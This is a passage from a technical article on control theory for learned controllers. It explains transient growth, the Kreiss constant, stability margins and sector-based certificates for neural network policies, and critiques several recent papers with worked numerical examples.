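$$A=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-0.95&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad B=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},$$

and let the policy be $-0.5x_1$ for negative $x_1$ and $-1.8x_1$ for positive $x_1$, which takes two ReLU units. The policy is continuous, and the closed loop has a spectral radius of 0.97 on either side. But the state $(-1,-0.54)$ moves to $(-0.04,0.95)$, then to $(0.97,0.04)$, then to $(-1.71,-0.92)$. After three steps it points in the same direction as at the start and is 1.71 times as long, so the loop is unstable. As with the alternating matrices, two stable pieces take turns in a way that neither eigenvalue calculation can detect.

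The singular-value test works better for loops with kinks. If the loop is continuous and the Jacobian of every piece has a spectral norm of at most $c$ in the same coordinates, the contraction proof still works, because the same bound applies on every piece that the line between two states crosses. No such coordinates exist for the example just given, so the test correctly does not certify that loop.

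Every physical controller has a kink where its action saturates, because motors and valves have limits. When an action is at its limit, small changes in the state no longer affect it, so its row of the policy Jacobian is zero. Suppose the action in the running example can't exceed 1 in size. The policy, $-0.5$ times the second coordinate, reaches this limit when the coordinate reaches 2. Beyond that, the closed-loop Jacobian is $A$, which has an eigenvalue of 1.3. The second coordinate still shrinks from a starting value of 3, since $1.3\times3-1=2.9$. From 3.5 it grows, and no policy with the same action limit could stop it. The coordinate can recover only from values below $1/0.3$, or about 3.33.

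The eigenvalues at the equilibrium are 0.9 and 0.8 whether the limit is 1 or 1,000. In the finer units, the contraction test certifies only the strip where the second coordinate stays between $-2$ and 2. It leaves out the states between 2 and 3.33 that also recover, but it never certifies a state that doesn't recover.

A local test misses the limit on the action even when the limit is smoothed. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues pass the action through an S-shaped function with slope one at the equilibrium, so that it leaves the behaviour there unchanged. Hu and colleagues build a similar S-shaped limit into their controller, but they verify the Lyapunov conditions over a whole region with the limit included. They use linearisation only in a small ball around the equilibrium, where the Lyapunov function and its rate of decrease both approach zero and a numerical solver struggles to distinguish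 them from zero. Outside the ball, a solver searches for a state that violates the conditions, and the proof is complete only if the solver can establish that none exists.

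## Why can a stable learned controller still amplify disturbances?

A spectral radius below one guarantees that small errors near an equilibrium die out, but they can become much larger first. Control theorists call this transient growth. The running example, $J=\begin{pmatrix}0.9&2\\0&0.8\end{pmatrix}$, has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, but it can make an error more than five times larger over six steps.

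### How shrinking parts add up to growth

The eigenvectors of $J$ are $(1,0)$, which shrinks by 10% per step, and $(1,-0.05)$, which shrinks by 20%. They are nearly parallel, so an error that points in another direction is the difference of two much longer vectors along them. For a unit error in the second coordinate,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=20\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}-20\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.05\end{pmatrix},\qquad J^t\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}=20\,(0.9^t)\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}-20\,(0.8^t)\begin{pmatrix}1\\-0.05\end{pmatrix}.$$

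At the start, the two parts cancel exactly in the first coordinate. Both then shrink, but the second part shrinks faster, so it cancels less and less of the first part.

| Step | First part | Second part | First coordinate of the error | Length of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 18 | 16 | 2 | 2.15 |
| 3 | 14.58 | 10.24 | 4.34 | 4.37 |
| 6 | 10.63 | 5.24 | 5.39 | 5.39 |
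| 12 | 5.65 | 1.37 | 4.27 | 4.27 |
| 20 | 2.43 | 0.23 | 2.20 | 2.20 |
| 29 | 0.94 | 0.03 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

By step 20 the second part has almost gone, and the error shrinks by about 10% per step, as the spectral radius predicts. The earlier amplification requires eigenvectors that are not perpendicular, so that the two parts can partly cancel, and different decay rates, so that the cancellation weakens over time.

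The spectral norm of $J^t$ is the largest factor by which any starting error can be multiplied after $t$ steps. It is 2.31 after one step and 3.55 after two, peaks at 5.42 at step 6, and stays above one through step 28. The starting error that grows most over six steps is in the direction $(0.10, 0.995)$, while the one that grows most in a single step is in the direction $(0.37, 0.93)$. An SVD of $J$ alone therefore doesn't give the height of the peak, and it gives only roughly the direction of the error that produces it.

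Suppose the first coordinate is a drone's distance from its planned path, and there is a wall five units away. A unit error in the second coordinate puts the drone into the wall at step 5, even though the linear loop would have brought it back. With a learned controller there is another worry, which is that the growth may carry the state away from the training data, to where the policy has a different Jacobian. (In the finer units of the previous section no error grows at all, so the units should reflect how much error the task tolerates.)

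A better policy can reduce the growth but not remove it. Replacing $K=(0,-0.5)$ with $K=(-0.1,-0.9)$ roughly halves the peak, to 2.67. No linear policy can get the peak below 2.19, the norm of the top row of $J$, $(0.9, 2)$, because that row comes from the plant and the action can't change it within one step. The better policy also has a larger Jacobian $K$, so a training penalty on the size of $K$ would discourage it.

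### Where the idea comes from

Much of the theory comes from fluid mechanics, where eigenvalue analysis had given wrong predictions for decades. For smooth flow between two fixed plates, it predicts instability from a Reynolds number of 5,772 (the Reynolds number rises with speed and falls with viscosity), but turbulence appears in experiments from about 1,000. When the plates slide past each other, it predicts stability at every Reynolds number, yet turbulence appears from about 350.

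Trefethen, Trefethen and colleagues (1993), in *Hydrodynamic Stability Without Eigenvalues*, put more of the blame on looking only at eigenvalues than on linearisation, the usual explanation. They calculated that the linearised flow can amplify a small disturbance by a factor of order $10^5$ while every eigenvector component decays.

Their paper also uses a two-coordinate model to show how transient growth can affect a nonlinear system. The linear part is stable but non-normal, and the nonlinear part only rotates the state, without adding energy. At one setting, the linear part alone amplifies disturbances by at most 6.28, but with the rotation included, a disturbance of 0.0005 grows to a size of about one. Doubling the model's Reynolds number doubles the linear growth but reduces the largest disturbance that still decays to one eighth of its size.

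The reason is feedback between the linear growth and the rotation. Linear growth enlarges the error and turns it into a direction that no longer grows. The rotation then turns some of it back into the growing direction. If the part that comes back is larger than the original error, the cycle repeats and the state never returns to equilibrium. The eigenvalue test is still correct in this model, but it applies only very close to the equilibrium. A learned controller is nonlinear too, so large transient growth at its equilibrium is a reason to test it with disturbances of realistic size.

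### Peak gain and the Kreiss constant

The peak gain is the largest spectral norm that the powers of $J$ reach:

$$G_{\text{peak}}=\max_{t\ge0}\|J^t\|_2.$$

The largest norm among the powers of $J$ is at least one, because $J^0$ is the identity. For a small matrix, the simplest way to find it is to compute the powers in order until one, $J^N$, has a norm below one. No later power can have a norm above the largest found so far, because every later power is a product of copies of $J^N$ and one of the earlier powers.

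The Kreiss constant bounds the peak gain without using powers. Suppose something pushes the loop at every step with a force $z^tv$, where $z$ is a complex number outside the unit circle. The loop can respond in step with the push, as $z^t(zI-J)^{-1}v$, so the norm of $(zI-J)^{-1}$, the resolvent, measures how strongly it responds. The constant weights this by the distance from the unit circle and takes the largest value:

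$$\mathcal K(J)=\sup_{|z|>1}\,(|z|-1)\,\big\|(zI-J)^{-1}\big\|_2 .$$

Mitchell (2019), in *Computing the Kreiss Constant of a Matrix*, gives the bound for a matrix with $n$ rows:

$$\mathcal K(J)\;\le\; G_{\text{peak}}\;\le\; e\,n\,\mathcal K(J).$$

The lower bound is easy to prove. The resolvent equals the sum of $J^t/z^{t+1}$ over all $t\ge0$, so its norm is at most $G_{\text{peak}}$ times the sum of $1/|z|^{t+1}$, which is $G_{\text{peak}}/(|z|-1)$. The upper bound is much harder. Kreiss's original 1962 factor was vastly larger than $en$, and by Mitchell's account, bringing it down took at least nine improvements over nearly thirty years. *Operators with small Kreiss constants* (2025) notes that the present factor is sharp in the sense that there are matrices of every size that nearly attain the bound as the size grows.

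In the running example, the Kreiss constant is 3.51, attained near $z=1.15$. The theorem therefore bounds the peak gain between 3.51 and 19.1, and the true value is 5.42. The upper bound is $en$ times the Kreiss constant, so it gets looser as the number of state coordinates $n$ grows. With 50 coordinates, $en$ is about 136. For a stable normal matrix, the Kreiss constant is one.

The constant also matters for model error because it equals the largest value of $(\rho_\varepsilon-1)/\varepsilon$, where $\rho_\varepsilon$ is the largest spectral radius the matrix can have after a change of norm $\varepsilon$. In the example, a change of norm 0.043 can move an eigenvalue from 0.9 to 1.15.

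Mitchell published the first algorithms guaranteed to find the Kreiss constant to any accuracy. Before that, people usually estimated it from a plot. *Fast Interpolation-based Globality Certificates for Computing Kreiss Constants* (2019) warns that when growth is fast, the region that determines the constant can be very small, so a coarse set of sample points can miss it. The loop then looks safer than it is.

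Although matrix powers are easy to compute, one reason to use the Kreiss constant is that a designer can minimise it with standard tools from robust control. Apkarian and Noll (2019), in *Optimizing the Kreiss constant*, tried this in continuous time on a plant with seven state coordinates, four inputs and one measurement. They compared four objectives for designing a controller with three internal states.

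| What the design minimised | Peak gain | Kreiss constant |
|---|---|---|
| Kreiss constant | 42.8 | 10.9 |
| Difference from a well-behaved reference system | 44.4 | 23.5 |
| Worst-case energy of the response | 57.1 | 24.8 |
| Growth rate at the first instant | 1,208 | 349.6 |

Without control, the peak gain was about 680. Three of the designs greatly reduced it, and the fourth increased it. The fourth did lower the initial growth rate, but that doesn't prevent large growth later, which is a reason not to judge a loop by the norm of a single Jacobian. The Kreiss constant is a useful objective, but it doesn't rank designs precisely. It is more than twice as large in the second row as in the first, although the peak gains are almost equal.

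Apkarian and Noll also added an actuator and a sensor to the nonlinear model from 1993. Their controller reduced the Kreiss constant from 4.36 to about one, and all the starting states they tried converged to zero, including those that had escaped before. None of these controllers was learned, but the objective does not depend on how a controller is obtained, so it could in principle serve as a training penalty at an equilibrium.

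### Steady noise

Peak gain describes the response to one disturbance. Real loops get a new one at every step, from sensor noise, gusts, or the random exploration that some policies add to their actions. Write this as

$$x(t+1)=J\,x(t)+G\,w(t),$$

where $w$ is noise with covariance $W$, independent from step to step, and $G$ describes how it enters the state. The present state is a sum of past disturbances, and the one from $k$ steps before the latest has passed through $J^k$. Since they are independent, their covariances add:

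$$\Sigma=\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}J^k\,G\,W\,G^{\mathsf T}(J^k)^{\mathsf T}.$$

The sum is finite when the spectral radius of $J$ is below one, and its diagonal holds the variances of the state coordinates. Every power of $J$ contributes to the sum, so a long period of moderate growth can raise these variances as much as a high peak.

In the running example, with independent noise of variance one in each coordinate, the total variance of the state is 367. Setting the coupling of 2 to zero would reduce it to 8.0 without changing the eigenvalues. Two loops with the same eigenvalues and noise can therefore differ 46-fold in total state variance.

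### Wu's experiments

Wu (2026), in *Input-Side Variance Suppression under Non-Normal Transient Amplification in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning*, argues that transient amplification is a neglected cause of jitter in policies trained by reinforcement learning. Most explanations focus on the source of the disturbances, such as exploration noise or a non-smooth policy. Wu separates the source from the closed-loop Jacobian, which amplifies the disturbances, and changes one while holding the other fixed.

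The first test varies how much the system amplifies disturbances while keeping the noise the same. The synthetic linear loops all have the same eigenvalues, with a spectral radius of 0.93, and differ only in their eigenvectors. Wu used a shear to bring the eigenvectors closer together, setting its strength to 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 10. For each loop, Wu computed the condition number of the eigenvector matrix, which rises as the eigenvectors become more parallel, and simulated 512 runs of 80 steps. The condition number had a correlation of 0.996 with peak gain and 0.970 with total state variance.

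These high correlations mostly follow from how the test was constructed. If the coupling in the running example is $c$ and the eigenvalues stay fixed, the upper right entry of $J^t$ is $10c\,(0.9^t-0.8^t)$. The peak gain is therefore nearly proportional to $c$ unless $c$ is small, and so is the condition number of the unit eigenvectors. The variance grows with $c^2$. Across 21 evenly spaced values from 0 to 10, the correlation between a number and its square is 0.965, so Wu's results are roughly what we should expect from the algebra alone. The test shows that eigenvectors matter, but it provides little evidence about how often trained policies have this problem.

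Outside such a family, the condition number gives only an upper bound, $\|J^t\|_2\le\kappa\,\rho^t$, where $\kappa$ is the condition number of the eigenvector matrix and $\rho$ is the spectral radius. *A New Approach to Controlling Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) uses a version of this bound. In the running example, $\kappa$ is 40, more than seven times the true peak gain.

Wu's second test keeps a strongly non-normal loop fixed and changes the source, by replacing white noise on the input with a smoothed version.

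| Quantity | White noise | Smoothed noise | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the action | 0.0399 | 0.00317 | 92.0% |
| Total variance of the state | 15.85 | 12.39 | 21.8% |
| Average largest state in a run | 7.42 | 5.56 | 25% |
| Peak gain | 5.55 | 5.55 | none |

The gap between the first two rows is the most useful result in the paper. Nearly four fifths of the state's variance remains after smoothing, but an engineer who looked only at the actions would think the problem was almost solved.

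Smoothing removes fast variation and keeps slow variation, and a loop with eigenvalues near one responds mainly to slow variation. The running example behaves almost the same way. If each smoothed value is 0.85 times the previous one plus 0.15 times the new noise, the variance of the noise falls by 92%, but the variance of the state falls by only 23%. Setting the coupling to zero makes the loop normal, and the same smoothing still reduces the state's variance by only 45%. The slow eigenvalues therefore account for part of the gap, and the coupling widens it.

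Wu's printed formula for the smoother doesn't match the reported 92% reduction in variance. The formula gives the new command a weight of 0.85 and the previous action 0.15, which would reduce the variance of white noise by only about 26%. Swapping the two weights would give about 92%.

The difference matters in practice because the formula smooths the policy's command along with the noise. This adds memory to the loop and changes the closed-loop Jacobian, contrary to Wu's description of the smoother as leaving the amplifier unchanged. In the running example, smoothing the command with a weight of 0.15 on the new value makes the loop unstable, with a spectral radius of 1.05. The loop stays stable with a weight of 0.85. The claim that smoothing leaves the peak gain unchanged holds only if the smoother acts on the noise alone, as it does in the second test.

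The third test uses a simulated quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. It covers four scenarios: ordinary hovering, a heavy payload, aggressive pitching, and a payload that doesn't match the model. Wu compared white noise with smoothed noise at three levels and included a check without noise. He ran 48 simulations of 80 steps for each of three random seeds.

| Noise level | Reduction in action variance | Reduction in state variance |
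|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 49.5% | 4.3% |
| 0.10 | 76.0% | 14.8% |
| 0.20 | 87.7% | 37.5% |

The same gap appears at every noise level. Both reductions increase with the noise, presumably because at low levels much of the variance comes from the manoeuvre, which smoothing the noise can't remove. The linearised loops had an average peak gain of 9.28, but peak gain doesn't predict how much smoothing helps. At the highest noise level, ordinary hovering and the heavy payload had similar peak gains, 9.84 and 9.65, but the state's variance fell by 52.6% in one and 25.8% in the other.

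The paper's title and introduction suggest that the quadrotor's controller was learned, but Wu calls it only the "raw controller" and specifies no training algorithm, network or reward. The experiment therefore supports the account for a nonlinear simulated aircraft, but does not show whether it holds for a trained policy. Wu also compared smoothing only with no smoothing, and says it still needs to be compared with the established methods that train policies to act smoothly.

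### A matrix that acts on actions

Li and Maulik (2026), in *SALSA-RL*, apply the spectral radius and the Kreiss constant to policies that certainly were trained, but to a different matrix. Their policy generates each action from the previous one:

1. An encoder network turns the previous action into a longer vector $z$, called the latent action.
2. A second network reads the state and outputs a square matrix $L$.
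3. The policy replaces $z$ by $(I+L)z$.
4. A decoder network turns the result into the next action, and the simulator clips it to the allowed range.

Li and Maulik then compute the spectral radius of $I+L$ at each state and call the policy locally stable where it is below one. They can also map the radius at states the policy has never visited, which they couldn't do from an ordinary record of its actions. On simple tasks, the design performs nearly as well as a standard policy. On a simulated humanoid with 21 actions, it earned a reward of up to 9,390, compared with 10,447 for a standard policy.

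On some tasks, the spectral radius matches the system's observed behaviour. For a pendulum that the policy must swing up and balance, it starts above one and falls below one as the pendulum comes upright. Li and Maulik show four runs of a spacecraft that should hover. One run ends in a crash, and in that run the spectral radius rose several steps before the motion looked wrong. They describe this early warning as consistent but give no false-alarm rate.

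Such a rate would depend heavily on the task. Among the other tasks, a two-legged walker had a spectral radius well above one for most of the time it walked successfully, while a policy that balanced a pole on a cart stayed close to one throughout. Li and Maulik therefore treat a high value as a warning for hovering but as normal for walking.

The Kreiss constant, used to look for transient growth in the pendulum's latent actions, stayed small in the standard task. Raising gravity from 10 to 15 and the mass from 1.0 to 1.1 left the policy unable to bring the pendulum upright, and the constant spiked repeatedly as the pendulum swung. The spikes occurred during a failure already visible in the pendulum's angle, so they are weak evidence that the constant predicts anything.

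The printed formula divides by the norm of the resolvent, whereas the standard definition multiplies by it. The expression then grows without limit as $|z|$ increases, so any finite value depends on which points the program samples. The formula also uses $L$, although the matrix that updates the latent action is $I+L$. If $L$ has an eigenvalue of 0.5, it can pass the paper's check for a spectral radius below one, but part of the latent action grows by 50% per step. Unless the code differs from the printed formula, the plotted values aren't Kreiss constants in the usual sense and don't bound any peak gain.

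Even a correct calculation would describe the policy more than the plant. The latent vector has more dimensions than the action, and the policy's action at each step depends only on $(I+L)z$ for the current $z$. Two policies can take identical actions throughout a run and still have different spectral radii, because their matrices can differ in directions that $z$ never takes.

$L$ doesn't include the plant's derivatives, $A$ and $B$. A policy passes the test if its latent actions settle quickly to a constant, but in the running example a constant action lets errors in the second coordinate grow by 30% per step. Li and Maulik say that stable latent actions don't imply a stable physical system. They offer the measure as a diagnostic of how regular the policy's decisions are, to be used alongside the state.

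The matrix that does describe the physical loop has to include the previous action as part of the state, since the policy remembers it. If $\pi_s$ and $\pi_a$ are the derivatives of the policy with respect to the state and the previous action, it is

$$\begin{pmatrix}A+B\pi_s & B\pi_a\\ \pi_s & \pi_a\end{pmatrix}.$$

The latent matrix enters $\pi_a$ directly. It also affects $\pi_s$ because $L$ changes with the state, but the spectral radius of $I+L$ at a fixed state does not capture this effect. For a pendulum at rest upright, finite differences in a simulator give $A$ and $B$, and computing the peak gain of the whole matrix then takes only a few matrix multiplications.

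## How much model error can the loop absorb?

The eigenvalues and the peak gain describe the loop as the engineer modelled it. The real plant has a slightly different mass or friction, and another training run would have produced a slightly different policy. The engineer therefore also needs to know the loop's stability margin, which is the size of the smallest change of a given kind that makes the loop unstable.

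The running example has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.8, which looks like a margin of 0.1. But suppose training had given the policy the slopes $(0.01, -0.5)$ and not $(0, -0.5)$. The closed-loop Jacobian would then be

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&2\\0.01&0.8\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of exactly 1 and 0.7, and some errors would never die out. With a slope of 0.02 they would grow by 5.6% per step. For a state of length one, the actions of the original policy and the one with slope 0.01 differ by at most 0.01, so a test set would hardly tell them apart.

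### Gain at each frequency

Singular values do reveal how fragile this loop is, if we take them at each frequency. Let a disturbance push the state at every step, so that $x(t+1)=Jx(t)+w(t)$, and let it oscillate as $w(t)=e^{i\theta t}v$. The angle $\theta$ sets the frequency, from a constant push at $\theta=0$ to one that reverses at every step at $\theta=\pi$. Once the initial transient has died out, the state oscillates at the same frequency:

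$$x(t)=e^{i\theta t}\,(e^{i\theta}I-J)^{-1}v.$$

The matrix $(e^{i\theta}I-J)^{-1}$ is the loop's frequency response from disturbance to state. It is the resolvent from the definition of the Kreiss constant, evaluated on the unit circle. If the disturbance enters through a matrix $B_w$ and only the outputs $Cx$ matter, the frequency response is $C(e^{i\theta}I-J)^{-1}B_w$. The singular values of the frequency response at each $\theta$ are the gains at that frequency, and engineers plot them as curves against frequency.

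| Length of one oscillation | Largest gain | Smallest gain |
|---|---|---|
| constant push | 100.6 | 0.50 |
| 63 steps | 66.8 | 0.50 |
| 31 steps | 35.3 | 0.49 |
| 13 steps | 9.05 | 0.47 |
| 6 steps | 2.91 | 0.43 |
| 2 steps | 0.91 | 0.32 |

The peak of the upper curve is the H-infinity norm, here 100.6. It also bounds the response to disturbances that don't oscillate. If the loop starts at rest and we measure a signal by the square root of its summed squares, the state is at most 100.6 times as large as the disturbance. The previous section's peak gain of 5.42 is much smaller because it measures the response to a single kick, whereas the effects of a slow push accumulate. A constant push of 0.01 on the second coordinate moves the loop's resting state to $(1, 0.05)$.

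### The small-gain theorem

Model error acts like a disturbance that depends on the state. The small-gain theorem gives a sufficient condition for preventing such a disturbance from sustaining itself. If two systems feed their outputs to each other and have gains of at most $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, in the sense just described, then the combined loop is stable when $\gamma_1\gamma_2<1$.

To see why, let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the inputs of the two systems, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be outside disturbances that add to them. Then

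$$\|e_1\|\le\|d_1\|+\gamma_2\|e_2\|,\qquad \|e_2\|\le\|d_2\|+\gamma_1\|e_1\|,$$

and substituting the second inequality into the first gives

$$\|e_1\|\le\frac{\|d_1\|+\gamma_2\|d_2\|}{1-\gamma_1\gamma_2}.$$

A signal shrinks each time it goes round the loop, so finite disturbances have finite effects, even if both systems are nonlinear. A careful proof applies this argument to the first $T$ steps, where every sum is finite, and then lets $T$ grow.

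The plant and the policy cannot serve as the two systems if the plant is unstable, as in the running example, because an unstable plant has no finite gain. No better proof could make this choice work, because an upper limit on the policy's gain also allows the policy that does nothing, which leaves the plant unstable.

The remedy is to close the loop with the linear policy first and put only the remaining error in the other system. Write the true loop as $x(t+1)=Jx(t)+w(t)$, where $w(t)$ is the linear model's error. This error may come from the plant, from the network's departure from its own linearisation, or, for a policy that acts on a learned latent state, from the latent model. If $\|w\|\le\varepsilon\|x\|$ at every step, the loop is stable whenever $100.6\,\varepsilon<1$, which allows errors up to 0.0099 times the length of the state, even if they are nonlinear and change over time.

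### Distance to instability

A limit of about 1% looks pessimistic, but for this loop no larger one would be correct. The distance to instability is the norm of the smallest matrix $E$ that makes $J+E$ unstable, and it equals

$$\min_{|z|=1}\ \sigma_{\min}(zI-J),$$

where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest singular value. Eigenvalues move continuously as $E$ grows from zero, so at the edge of stability $J+E$ has an eigenvalue $z$ on the unit circle. If $v$ is its eigenvector, of length one, then $Ev=(zI-J)v$, so the norm of $E$ is at least $\sigma_{\min}(zI-J)$. This bound is attainable. Let $v$ be the input direction with the smallest gain and $u$ the matching output direction, so that $(zI-J)v=\sigma_{\min}u$. Then $E=\sigma_{\min}uv^{*}$, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose, puts an eigenvalue exactly at $z$.

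The smallest singular value of a matrix is one over the largest singular value of its inverse. The distance to instability is therefore one over the H-infinity norm of the frequency response. This distance is the limit given by the small-gain theorem.

In the example the minimum occurs at $z=1$:

$$I-J=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&-2\\0&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \sigma_{\min}=\frac{0.1\times0.2}{2.012}=0.0099.$$

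The distance is the determinant divided by the largest singular value. The two eigenvalues fix the determinant, and the largest singular value comes almost entirely from the coupling of 2. Without the coupling, the distance would be 0.1, as expected from the eigenvalues. The slope change of 0.01 is therefore close to the worst possible change of its size.

The policy $K=(-0.1,-0.9)$, which halved the peak gain in the previous section, also raises the distance to 0.10. Here the minimum occurs at a complex $z$, and the matrix $E$ that attains it has complex entries. A real-valued error may have to be somewhat larger to destabilise the loop, so 0.10 is a conservative figure.

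Like any singular value, the distance depends on the units of the coordinates. Measuring the second coordinate in units 20 times finer makes the distance almost nine times larger.

### Errors of a known form

The distance to instability allows for errors in every entry of $J$, but engineers often know which entries are wrong. For example, they may know that only one entry can increase.

| Entry that increases | Smallest increase that destabilises the loop |
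|---|---|
| 0.9 (first coordinate on itself) | 0.1 |
| 2 (second coordinate on first) | none |
| 0 (first coordinate on second) | 0.01 |
| 0.8 (second coordinate on itself) | 0.2 |

An error in the coupling alone cannot destabilise the loop, because the matrix stays triangular and its eigenvalues do not change. An error in the entry below the diagonal is more dangerous because it lets the first coordinate feed back into the second, and the coupling then doubles that feedback.

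Errors can also combine. If the coupling turns out to be 3 and not 2, the tolerance of the lower left entry falls from 0.01 to 0.0067. The structured singular value deals with such combinations. Let $M$ be the frequency response that the errors act on, and let $\Delta$ be an error matrix of the permitted form, for example diagonal if each component has its own separate error. Then

$$\mu(M)=\frac{1}{\min\{\|\Delta\|_2:\ \Delta \text{ has the permitted form and } \det(I-M\Delta)=0\}},$$

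or zero if no such $\Delta$ exists. A loop withstands all permitted linear errors smaller than one over the peak of $\mu$ across frequencies. When every matrix is permitted, $\mu(M)$ is just the largest singular value.

Computing $\mu$ exactly is hard, so programs compute an upper bound. For diagonal errors, $\mu(M)\le\|\Theta M\Theta^{-1}\|_2$ for every invertible diagonal $\Theta$, and a program can search for the $\Theta$ that gives the lowest bound. This is the same kind of search as the earlier one for good units, but here its purpose is to exclude directions of error that can't occur.

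### Disk margins

Aviation regulators state robustness requirements in older terms, as gain and phase margins. A gain margin is how far the action can be scaled up or down before the loop becomes unstable, and a phase margin is how far it can lag. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler (2024) point out in *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* that a loop can have large margins of both kinds and still become unstable after an arbitrarily small change in gain and phase together.

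They use the disk margin, which covers both at once. At each frequency the action may be multiplied by any complex number in the disk

$$\left\{\frac{1+\delta/2}{1-\delta/2}:\ |\delta|<\alpha\right\}.$$

This is the balanced version; the general definition has a second parameter that skews the disk. A real number in the disk changes the gain, and a complex number of length one changes only the timing. Junnarkar and colleagues require $\alpha=0.353$, which allows the action to be scaled by a factor from 0.70 to 1.43 (3 decibels either way) and to lag by up to 20 degrees.

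The running example easily meets this requirement. Its disk margin is 0.5, which allows gains from 0.6 to 1.67 and lags of up to 28 degrees. If only the gain changes, the loop stays stable up to a gain of 4.6. But the slope change of 0.01 destabilises it. The disk describes how a faulty actuator might alter the policy's action, and since this policy ignores the first coordinate, no scaling or delay can make it respond to that coordinate. A loop can therefore have a large disk margin at the actuator and still tolerate almost no error in the policy itself.

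### Enclosing a neural network

These tools need a linear loop, and a neural network has no frequency response, since an oscillating input generally produces an output with other frequencies in it. Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020), in *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, deal with this by separating the network's weights, which are linear, from its activation functions. They then enclose each activation function between two straight lines. A function $\varphi$ lies in the sector $[a,b]$ if

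$$(\varphi(\nu)-a\nu)(b\nu-\varphi(\nu))\ge0,$$

so that its graph stays between the lines of slope $a$ and $b$ through the origin. The S-shaped function tanh lies in the sector $[0,1]$ for all inputs. For inputs between $-0.6$ and $0.6$ it lies in the much narrower sector $[0.895,1]$.

The narrower sector matters because a proof has to work for every function in the sector. Suppose the policy in the running example is $-0.5\tanh(x_2)$, where $x_2$ is the second coordinate. The sector $[0,1]$ contains the zero function, so a proof based on it would also have to stabilise the plant with no control at all, which is impossible. If $x_2$ stays below 1.51 in size, the lower slope is above 0.6 and the proof works. In this case the limit is exact, since beyond 1.51 the real policy is too weak to bring $x_2$ back. (A Lipschitz constant for the whole network, the subject of the next section, is a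 cruder enclosure that limits the size of the response but ignores its sign.)

Yin and colleagues combine the sectors with a quadratic Lyapunov function $V(x)=x^{\mathsf T}Px$. Let $\nu_i$ and $\omega_i$ be the input and output of activation $i$, measured from their values at the equilibrium. A solver looks for a positive definite $P$ and weights $\lambda_i\ge0$ such that

$$V(x(t+1))-V(x(t))+\sum_i\lambda_i(\omega_i-a_i\nu_i)(b_i\nu_i-\omega_i)<0$$

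for all nonzero combinations of states and activation outputs. The real activations make every term of the sum non-negative, so $V$ must fall. With the sectors fixed, this inequality is linear in $P$ and $\lambda$, which makes the search a semidefinite programme, a type of convex optimisation that standard software solves. A second condition keeps the ellipsoid $V\le1$ inside the region where the narrow sectors hold. Every trajectory that starts in the ellipsoid then converges to the equilibrium.

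The user has to choose the range of activation inputs in advance. A small range gives narrow sectors but confines the ellipsoid to a small region, while a large range gives sectors that may be too loose to prove stability. Yin and colleagues suggest trying a grid of values.

Model errors enter the same inequality. An unknown component with gain at most 0.1, input $p$ and output $q$ contributes a term proportional to $0.1^2\|p\|^2-\|q\|^2$. More general errors, such as delays, need integral quadratic constraints, which hold only when summed over time. The plant's own nonlinearity can be included in the same way. For an inverted pendulum, Yin and colleagues put the difference between the angle and its sine in a sector of $[0,0.087]$, valid up to 0.73 radians. They gave the torque limit its own sector and kept the rest of the plant linear.

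Their other example is a car that must stay in its lane at 28 metres per second. Reinforcement learning trained the steering policy, a network with two layers of 32 tanh units. The real steering angle could differ from the command by the output of any stable linear system with gain up to 0.1. The method certified an ellipsoid of starting states for all such errors.

Yin and colleagues then added a constraint on the slopes of the activation functions, which links each activation's values at successive steps. The determinant of $P^{-1}$, restricted to the car's state, rose from $3.2\times10^5$ to $1.1\times10^6$. An ellipsoid's volume grows with the square root of this determinant, so the certified volume increased by a factor of about 1.9, not the 3.4 implied by their description of the two as proportional. The slope constraint also let them widen the range of inputs to the first layer to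 1.4 before the solver failed, compared with 0.67 without it.

### Training with the certificate

A certificate can also shape the policy during training. Junnarkar and colleagues alternate a step of reinforcement learning with a check of the disk margin. If the new network fails the check, a semidefinite programme moves its parameters to those of a nearby network that passes.

The test used a simulated cart carrying a flexible rod, with three training runs for each type of controller. The highest possible reward was 4,000.

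| Controller | Guaranteed disk margin | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neural networks without constraint | none | about 3,000 |
| Neural network with constraint | 0.353 | about 2,250 |
| Linear controller with constraint | 0.353 | about 1,500 |

The network beats a linear controller with the same guarantee by half, which is a good argument for using a network where regulations demand a margin. But the guarantee applies only to a simplified model with a rigid rod, and its condition omits the simulation's 20-newton force limit. The experiment also includes no runs with a deliberately altered plant.

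Some of the lost reward may come from the method of proof, although Junnarkar and colleagues present it as the usual trade-off between performance and robustness. They use the sector $[0,1]$ for all inputs, so the inequality has to hold even with every activation at zero. The linear part of their controller must therefore stabilise the cart by itself. A network might have the required margin without meeting this condition. The paper doesn't report the margins of the unconstrained networks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

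### Plants known only within limits

Sometimes only a range is known for each entry of a plant's $A$ and $B$ matrices. Zhang and Xu's *Robust Stability of Neural Network Control Systems with Interval Matrix Uncertainties* extends the sector method to this case by rewriting the inequality so that it is linear in $A$ and $B$. The inequality then holds for the whole range if it holds at every corner, where each entry is at its lower or upper limit.

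With $n$ state coordinates and $m$ actions, there can be $2^{n(n+m)}$ corners. Six coordinates and three actions give up to $2^{54}$, or about $10^{16}$. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Zhang and Xu therefore replace the corners with a single, stricter inequality that bounds the combined effect of all the deviations.

The two tests were compared on chains of carts joined by springs and dampers, with stiffness and damping uncertain by 5%. The controllers were small networks that imitated an optimisation-based controller.

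| Carts | Time, all corners | Time, single inequality | Certified volume, all corners | Certified volume, single inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.103 s | 0.098 s | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 2.153 s | 0.142 s | 288.9 | 288.2 |
| 3 | 673.4 s | 0.169 s | 2,051 | 2,036 |
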